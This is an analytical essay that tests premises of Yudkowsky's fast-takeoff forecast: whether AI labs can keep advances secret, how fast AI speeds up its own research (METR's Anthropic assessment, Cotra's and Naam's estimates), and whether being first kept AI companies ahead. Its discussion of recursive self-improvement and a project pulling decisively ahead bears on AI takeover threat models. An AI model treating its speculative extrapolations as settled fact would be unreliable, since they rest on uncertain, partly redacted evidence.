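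A hidden model would matter much more if it helped to build its successor. GPT-4 could do little of OpenAI's research during the seven months before the public knew about it, so the company gained a head start in testing and selling the model, but that lead hardly compounded. Today's internal models can write code and run experiments, which makes it more relevant that, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a project needs to keep a secret only for as long as the takeoff lasts. Developers have so far kept models secret for months, which would be long enough for a takeoff of weeks but not for one of two years.

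The premise that a project can deliberately keep its advances to itself has been only partly tested. Developers that hid their methods but sold their models gained months at most, and full secrecy has only begun to look like something a leading company might choose. Even under full secrecy, some advances would be hard to hide because their results are worth announcing. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and once the company published the proof, every rival knew roughly what such a model could do.

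## The premise that AI would rapidly improve itself

The fourth premise is that an AI past some threshold of ability will improve itself within weeks, or a couple of years at most. Yudkowsky first argued for this in 2008, without numbers. In 2013 he tried to work out what people would need to measure, and in November 2026 METR published an estimate from inside one of the leading companies.

### The nuclear pile

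In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking an AI gets by spending its thinking on better algorithms, faster chips or more chips. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. In a pile of uranium, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially.

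Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of the pile a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times the size of the one before, and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The climb was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. Without that delay, the same growth per generation would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand, but someone who had only extrapolated from the earlier pulls would have expected the level to flatten again.

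Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and that nobody understood thinking well enough to make such exact predictions about AI. But he used k to separate three views of self-improvement:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Useful ideas get exponentially harder to find, so an AI that puts in an amount of work w improves by only log(w). With 1,000 units of work, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the total to 6.915, and the next round adds less than 0.00001.
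- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI progress depends on the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part. Growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would eventually double every month to every year.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with quick returns).** The first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, and pulls away.

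His main evidence for the explosion was still human evolution, in which each step up in intelligence did not take exponentially longer than the one before.

Chip production is AI's counterpart to the late neutrons. An AI that rewrites its software can use the gain at once, but one that needs better chips has to wait for a factory to make them. Yudkowsky's explosion requires software improvements alone to sustain the loop of self-improvement.

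### A model with one number

A simple model shows how much depends on the returns to research. Let R be all the research done so far and S the quality of the software, which can be read as a compute multiplier. Suppose that

S = R^r

where r measures the returns. Each time total research doubles, software doubles r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does it twice as fast:

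dR/dt = aS

where a is a constant. To double S, the AI has to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

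| Doubling of software | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 3rd | 24 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 4th | 48 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 5th | 96 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 15.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |

With r at 0.5, software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. With r at 2 and a first doubling that takes six months, the tenth doubling takes eight days, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20.5 months. Real software would hit some physical limit first, but the model shows how a loop that starts this slowly can end in a jump that takes only weeks.

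The boundary is at r = 1, where growth is exponential, as in Yudkowsky's example of the reinvested bond. His claim that a loop will almost always fizzle or explode holds in this model, because steady growth requires r to be exactly 1. But near the boundary it takes years to tell which will happen. If the first doubling takes six months, a 32-fold gain takes 27 months when r is 1.1 and 35 months when r is 0.9, although the first loop will eventually explode and the second will fizzle. For the explosion to finish within Yudkowsky's limit of two years, a loop with the same starting pace needs an r of about 1.7 or more.

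### Experiments need chips

The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a formula that he attributes to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is roughly

(labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With this formula, doubling labour while compute stays fixed makes research only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the AI's labour grows in proportion to S and compute is fixed, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. An explosion then requires r above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With r at 2, the doublings still get shorter, but only from 6 months to 5.8 and then 5.6, so the explosion comes after almost 15 years rather than 20 months.

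Compute isn't fixed, however. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which alone speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If compute rose eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research effort would grow 5.1-fold. This could keep progress very fast without a self-sustaining loop, but most of it would depend on how fast factories can make chips.

The result depends heavily on the exponents, which nobody has measured well. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for scarce chips. If researchers had no way to test ideas with less compute, adding labour would eventually stop helping.

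### How much of the research AI already does

AI research automation is well under way. The *Technical primer* published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 reports that AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI uses the term recursive self-improvement for a fully automated loop. Dario Amodei of Anthropic defines it more loosely, as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Recursive self-improvement has already begun by his definition but not by AISI's.

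The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its software. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026.

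Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

Kwa tried to convert the eightfold figure into a gain in research productivity. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helped only with coding. In the same kind of formula, with equal exponents for coding and everything else, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. He also considered the extreme case in which more code is useless without an equal increase in everything else. Code output could then have at most doubled, so the eightfold rise rules that case out.

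The result depends on whether AI's lines of code are as useful as those people wrote before. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable task. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, and AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the gain falls to about twofold. Researchers may also be writing a lot of barely useful code because coding has become so easy. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagreed with his approach.

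By Greenblatt's formula, if researchers become 2.8 times as productive, a company's overall research becomes only 1.77 times as fast. Kwa calculated that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive as before to double the pace, which he thought might happen within a year or so.

In a March 2026 survey, the median Anthropic respondent gave a higher figure, estimating that AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee worked four hours for every hour on the clock. It calls that very unlikely, but says that if it were true, it would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

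### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had itself been sceptical of such surveys. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

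METR's staff then spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, looking at Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team's work equalled that of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

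*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. METR also learned the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

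The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

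The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed the way it analysed the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any speed-up to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

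Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

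Anthropic's public estimate had been slightly lower. Its public August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

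### Whether the whole field has sped up

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR offered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a worse guide to their real progress. Only the first explanation would lower the estimate for Anthropic.

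Anthropic may also have been catching up. OpenAI had the best public model for nearly all of the 14 months up to November 2025, and by mid-2026 the two companies were level. A company that catches up must improve faster than the frontier for a while, with or without help from AI. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would also make its later progress look faster by comparison.

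The public scores on Epoch AI's index show less of a speed-up. The top public score rose about 16 points a year between August 2025 and October 2026, compared with 15.5 a year in the fit from April 2024 to December 2025. Unreleased models explain some of the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a sceptic looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That explanation no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are included. But METR's inside data came from Anthropic, so the comparison would miss a similar speed-up in other companies' unreleased models.

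Before METR's assessment, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might instead have come from Anthropic using unusually large amounts of compute for Mythos Preview, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR's finding on training compute counts against this explanation, at least for the year as a whole.

Acceleration doesn't by itself show a feedback loop, because a new method can also speed up progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. One was a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, as software does in the simple model when r is above 1. Epoch AI found acceleration and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented.

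### Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers that researchers have found. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speed-up has to come from the multipliers. Suppose compute and better methods each used to supply 0.5 units of progress. To double the total to 2 units, methods have to supply 1.5, which is three times as much. If compute used to supply only a third of progress, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three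 times.

She next accounts for researchers' need for compute to run experiments, as well as time. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the rate of finding multipliers is proportional to (labour)^0.5 × (compute)^0.5. If compute for experiments hasn't sped up, finding multipliers two to three times as fast requires the square of that increase in labour, or four to nine times as much.

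She then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the doubled pace. After several months, she guesses, the speed-up in labour must be about tenfold. She compares it to researchers living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This differs from giving each of them nine assistants, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one.

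The squaring makes the result sensitive to her assumptions. The table shows how much labour must speed up under her method, before the adjustment for harder ideas, when labour has a larger or smaller share in research.

| How much faster multipliers improve | Labour's share 0.55 | 0.5 (Cotra) | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 2.5 times | 5.3 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 3 times | 7.4 | 9 | 15.6 |

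She also attributes the whole doubling to AI. If AI caused only 80% of it, as METR guessed, multipliers need to improve 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast rather than 2.5 to 3, and labour must speed up five- to sevenfold rather than six- to ninefold. If the true speed-up is 1.4, METR's figure with all developers included, the same steps give a labour speed-up of only about threefold. The required labour speed-up is even smaller if Anthropic has shifted more of its chips to experiments.

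Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff gave a figure similar to her tenfold one. In informal polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence because the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. In an earlier METR study, developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Those developers were less used to AI tools, but the study shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

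Her conclusion that AI must have sped up labour by more than it sped up progress is robust, because it follows whenever progress depends on chips at all. The tenfold figure is much less robust, because it combines METR's uncertain doubling, an assumed formula and a rough allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

### Naam's case against an explosion

On 27 September, six weeks before METR's assessment, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He nevertheless agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress.

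His reasons mostly concern diminishing returns. Keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, ideas get harder to find, and better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He also argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's data show the self-improvement loop is weak. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He warns that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he wants better data.

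Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile helps relate Naam's estimate to METR's. On a scale where a loop of strength 1 sustains itself, Naam's figures put today's loop between 0.1 and 0.2. A weak loop still amplifies progress from other sources, such as more staff and chips. In a loop of strength g, each unit of outside progress improves AI enough to add g units, which add g² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − g). At strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, AI would speed up progress by factors of 1.11 and 1.25.

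Others expected effects of about that size. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for the US government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research. They claimed that the companies were close to fully automating such research. The think tank IFP assessed the letter and found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but thought that people understood much less about how far automation would accelerate AI.

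If METR is right that AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, Naam, Greenblatt and METR's staff all underestimated the speedup. In the formula, a steady pace of 1.8 times the old rate requires a loop strength of about 0.44. That is two to four times Naam's estimate, but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. Naam could therefore have underestimated the effect and still be right that there will be no explosion.

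The calculation assumes that the pace has settled. If the pace is still rising, the speed-up so far is weak evidence of the loop's strength, which could even be above 1. The pace could also be temporarily high because AI has just taken over most of the coding, a gain the company can make only once.

### Whether the pace will level off

METR's evidence concerns a faster pace, while the premise is that the pace will keep increasing. An initial rise can level off, as it did in Fermi's reactor experiment, where the neutron count rose each time he had the control rod pulled out further but stopped rising by itself until the last pull. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic's doubled pace will hold steady or keep increasing.

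Successive estimates of the speed-up have risen, but that is not evidence that the speed-up itself is growing. Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 in the September documents for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 for a later Haiku model, and then METR's 1.9. Each estimates the average speed-up since about the same starting point, and the last rose mainly because it included more internal models. According to Brinsa, the newer models did make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. To show compounding, METR would have to find that progress was faster in the latest few months than in the few before them.

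There are some reasons to expect the pace to rise further. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to more acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra writes in a subtitle that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the speed-up compounds and the trend continues. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

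These forecasts depend on extending a short trend, and AISI warns that progress could slow as well as speed up. Cotra's own adjustment for harder ideas counts against a compounding loop, because it implies that AI must keep getting better at research just to maintain the current pace. The speed-up is also clearest on tasks that a program can grade. Choosing which problem to work on isn't that kind of task, and people still do most of it.

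A climb will also be harder to measure than the first doubling. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned on 20 November that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR says the same of Anthropic's benchmarks, which Anthropic's best models increasingly saturate. Saturated tests would make a real acceleration look like a slowdown, so sceptics and believers could interpret the same flat scores in opposite ways.

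A jump within weeks is much further from anything METR observed. A FOOM of the kind Yudkowsky described, say 20 years of work in four weeks, requires a pace 260 times the old one, not twice. AI developers also still make most large gains by training new models, and DeepSeek-V3's final training run alone took about eight weeks. A self-improvement loop that depends on such runs can't repeat several times a month, however fast the AI thinks. To go faster, the AI would have to find improvements that need little training, or use far more chips.

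The premise is about how fast AI would improve itself after reaching a certain level of ability, which it probably hasn't reached yet. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. Yudkowsky's two years could be counted from when AI can make such contributions. If, two years after that, the leading companies are improving their models only three or four times as fast as in 2024, the premise will have failed, even though progress would be faster than almost anyone expected in 2008.

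## Whether being first in the market kept AI companies ahead

The fifth premise of the forecast is that the rewards of being first compound. Yudkowsky was thinking of technical advances that speed up later ones, but the premise also has a commercial version, in which a developer could pull ahead even if AI never improved itself very fast. The company with the first good product attracts the most users, who bring in the most revenue and data. The revenue buys the most computing power, which together with the data produces the best model, and the best model attracts more users.

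OpenAI had the first chance to start this loop because it released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than three months before Anthropic released Claude. By autumn 2026, ChatGPT was still the leading consumer chatbot, but Anthropic was earning far more money than OpenAI.

### How strong each link has to be

An AI company's users bring revenue, revenue buys compute, compute improves the model, and a better model attracts users. If a company has twice as many users as its nearest rival, but each of these four steps passes on slightly less than the full advantage, its lead shrinks. For example, if a twofold lead at one step becomes a lead of 2^0.8, or 1.74-fold, at the next, the company's lead in users falls to 2^(0.8⁴), or 1.33-fold, after one round and to 1.12-fold after two.

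A lead grows only if the four exponents multiply to more than 1, so one low exponent can outweigh three high ones (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.5 is 0.86). Nobody has measured these exponents for AI, partly because model quality has no natural unit, but four years of competition give some idea of which are low.

### Pioneers in other industries

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught that companies gained an advantage by being first to market. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, popularised the term "first-mover advantage" and asked for proof that the advantage existed. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, they named three possible sources. A pioneer may lead in technology because it has had longer to learn. It may tie up scarce inputs, such as the best sites or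 distribution channels, before rivals need them. Its customers may stay out of loyalty or because switching is costly.

Montgomery and Lieberman also describe the advantages of arriving late. A follower can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, wait until it is clear which products people want, and enter when a new technology makes the old one obsolete. Pioneers are often slow to change, which helps followers too.

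Most early studies found that pioneers did better. In PIMS, a large database of businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. But the database left out firms that had failed, and 52% of the firms in it described themselves as pioneers. An often-cited magazine comparison found that 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 were still first in 1983, but it chose brands that already led their markets, whether or not they had entered first.

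In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) tried to avoid these problems by using published historical records to identify who had sold first. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the pioneers' average market share was much lower than earlier studies had found. Early market leaders did much better in the long run, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. For example, Remington Rand sold the first mainframe computer in 1951, but IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

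UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2005 article by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, who found that pioneers had better chances in markets that change slowly and see no important technological advances. A later study of European mobile phone companies found that second-generation pioneers lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports a similar pattern across 36 product categories, and also found that pioneers do better where customers care about variety and worse where they care about quality.

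Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he thinks being first is better in some circumstances. He also doubts that anyone can settle the question, because researchers can't agree on where one market ends and the next begins. The generative AI market, for example, could be dated from 2017, when Google's researchers published the transformer, from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, or from 2022, when ChatGPT created a mass market. Whichever date is used, quality matters a great deal in this market and a new generation of the product arrives every few months, so based on this research one would expect the pioneer to lose its lead.

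### Users and revenue since ChatGPT

In 2023 OpenAI was far ahead commercially. According to Sacra's *Considering the advanced state of OpenAI, what opportunities exist for competitors*, it was heading for more than $200 million in revenue that year, while Anthropic's was minimal. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that under 1% of American businesses were paying Anthropic in mid-2023. The table shows what happened later. The shares of businesses come from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, and the revenue figures come from Anthropic's filings and press reports about OpenAI.

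| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying, October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| Businesses paying, April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | about $3.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | about $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |

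In a single year, Anthropic went from well under half of OpenAI's revenue to 1.7 times as much. These approximate figures follow from growth rates in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic's revenue figure includes everything that customers spend on its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But Anthropic's figure would have to fall by about 40% to equal OpenAI's. Ramp's numbers are also limited, because they cover mostly American companies and count how many pay, not how much they spend (The Decoder, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, 2026). *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in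 Anthropic, that Anthropic has 55% of what businesses spend on calling language models from their own software, close to double OpenAI's share.

Pejic judges that ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, though its lead is shrinking fast as Google puts its Gemini models into search and smartphones. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes an analyst who thought in June that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". By then, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, OpenAI had reportedly missed some of its own user and revenue targets. OpenAI's finance chief replied that demand was a "vertical wall".

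Being first therefore gave OpenAI the most users, but those users did not bring in the most money. Most people use chatbots for free, while businesses that use a model to work on their software pay for every token. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by usage. OpenAI has since moved in the same direction, and in November its president said that most of its revenue came from businesses. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February and expected them to earn about $1 billion a year, which is 2% of the $50 billion annual revenue rate it reported in the autumn.

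### From revenue to compute and better models

Anthropic puts money from customers into research, according to its accounts. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion, about 60% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure to develop future models.

OpenAI has kept up without this because investors have paid instead. In the third quarter it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, leaving an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, while Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits. Anthropic's stock-market listing and the private share sale alongside it raised $107 billion this autumn, according to Pejic, more than six times its third-quarter revenue. As long as investors will finance any company close to the lead, one that earns less can still buy as many chips.

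Scarce inputs are a more promising source of lasting advantage. Golder and Tellis mention that where there are few suppliers, a pioneer can sign long contracts that keep them from serving later entrants. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, after it had to buy computing power at short notice for much higher prices in the third quarter. If other companies can't get chips because Anthropic has reserved them, its revenue lead could last. But Anthropic is not the pioneer in this market, and at least $390 billion of its commitments are to Amazon, Google's parent company, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, which all sell AI of their own and were still willing to supply a competitor.

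Under the scaling law, compute gives a company little advantage in model quality when its rivals have budgets of similar size. The value of user data is harder to assess. ChatGPT has had the most conversations to learn from since 2022, but DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in mathematics with far fewer users. Records of professional programmers at work may be more useful than casual conversation, but that would favour Anthropic rather than OpenAI, which came first.

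### A better model without a bigger business, and the reverse

OpenAI had the best released model on Epoch AI's index for nearly all of the 14 months up to November 2025, but during that period it stopped gaining business customers. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) shows that OpenAI's share was lower in October than at its August peak. Although no Claude model ranked first on the index that year, Anthropic's share had doubled by October from 7% in March.

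The most likely explanation is that businesses were buying coding ability in particular. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has 54% of the corporate market for AI coding, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). A model can trail on a general index and still be the one that programmers prefer. GitHub had been selling Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models, since 2022, so Anthropic was not first in this market either. Anthropic looks more like IBM than Remington Rand, as an early leader that learned from another company's pioneering product.

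Anthropic then had a bigger business than OpenAI while its models were arguably not the best. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company had a rough patch in the third quarter, when many users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Anthropic still earned 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. ChatGPT also remained the leading consumer product after Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's models on the index in November 2025.

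Quality seems to affect sales within a few months. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the revenue it added fell from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Over the same two quarters, OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to almost 50%. Dina reports that new models, steep price cuts and a bigger effort on AI agents drove OpenAI's recovery. Factors other than quality may have slowed Anthropic. Mowshowitz mentions claims that usage falls in the summer, and Anthropic says that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the two quarters.

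Customers who switch quickly to a better model reward the leader, which strengthens the last link in the commercial loop. But they will switch just as quickly when a rival's model is better or cheaper, so the leader can't count on keeping them for the next round.

### How easily customers switch

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks businesses can change models at little cost. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian (2026) points out that OpenAI's Codex does the same tasks as Anthropic's coding tool for less money, and that some of the fastest-growing sellers on Ramp's platform offer cheap access to open-weight models.

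In an earlier post from 2026, *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian found that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year before. Anthropic's share of businesses was then below the 34.4% it reached in April, so at least 46% of its business customers were also paying OpenAI. Kharazian suggests that different teams may prefer different models, with engineers using one and sales staff another, or that companies may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. Only the second explanation would allow a lasting leader to emerge, and the overlap would then have to shrink.

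PitchBook's analysts argue that customers become locked in. They estimate that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months but that switching costs last. Companies have built Claude Code into their regulatory compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software, so replacing it means redoing that work as well as choosing another model.

However, Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future work, less than it earned in that quarter. It is now offering cheaper tokens to customers who agree to spend a fixed minimum over several years, which it would have less reason to do if it were confident that switching was already too difficult.

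Price is the most obvious reason for customers to leave. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheap Chinese models attract companies that care about cost, but saw no visible effect yet on the number that pay OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's data may not show when a company keeps its subscription but sends most of its work elsewhere.

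Customers have therefore been free to switch, and many already have the rival product installed. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in its weak quarter, so some customers evidently stay through a weak period. This inertia protects a lead for a few months, which helps a company that can produce a better model in that time. It didn't stop Anthropic from taking OpenAI's lead among businesses in about a year.

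### Anthropic's forecast of 2023

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a presentation that Anthropic was showing to investors. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and build a "frontier model" ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic also made a forecast, which *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* reproduces from TechCrunch's article: "We believe that companies that train the best 2025/26 models will be too ..."

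Anthropic had a financial motive for saying this, because investors are more likely to invest now if they think they will soon lose the chance. It was still a real prediction with a date, so it can be tested. "Subsequent cycles" most naturally means the models that come after those of 2026, so the test starts in 2027, and two years of releases seems a fair length for it. "Anyone" could mean every competitor of the leading company, only developers outside a leading group, or only newcomers. The plural "companies" makes the first reading the least natural, but investors who read it that way would have had the most reason to hurry.

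| Who would be unable to catch up | Success | Failure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rival of the top developer | The developer with the best model at the end of 2026 stays ahead through 2028 | Another developer overtakes it | Already false of the best model of 2025 |
| Developers outside the leading group | Only members of the group hold first place through 2028, and the others fall further behind | An outsider draws level | Too early, with no sign of the gap widening |
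| Companies that start after 2026 | None of them reaches the frontier by the end of 2028 | One of them does | Too early, but likely to succeed |

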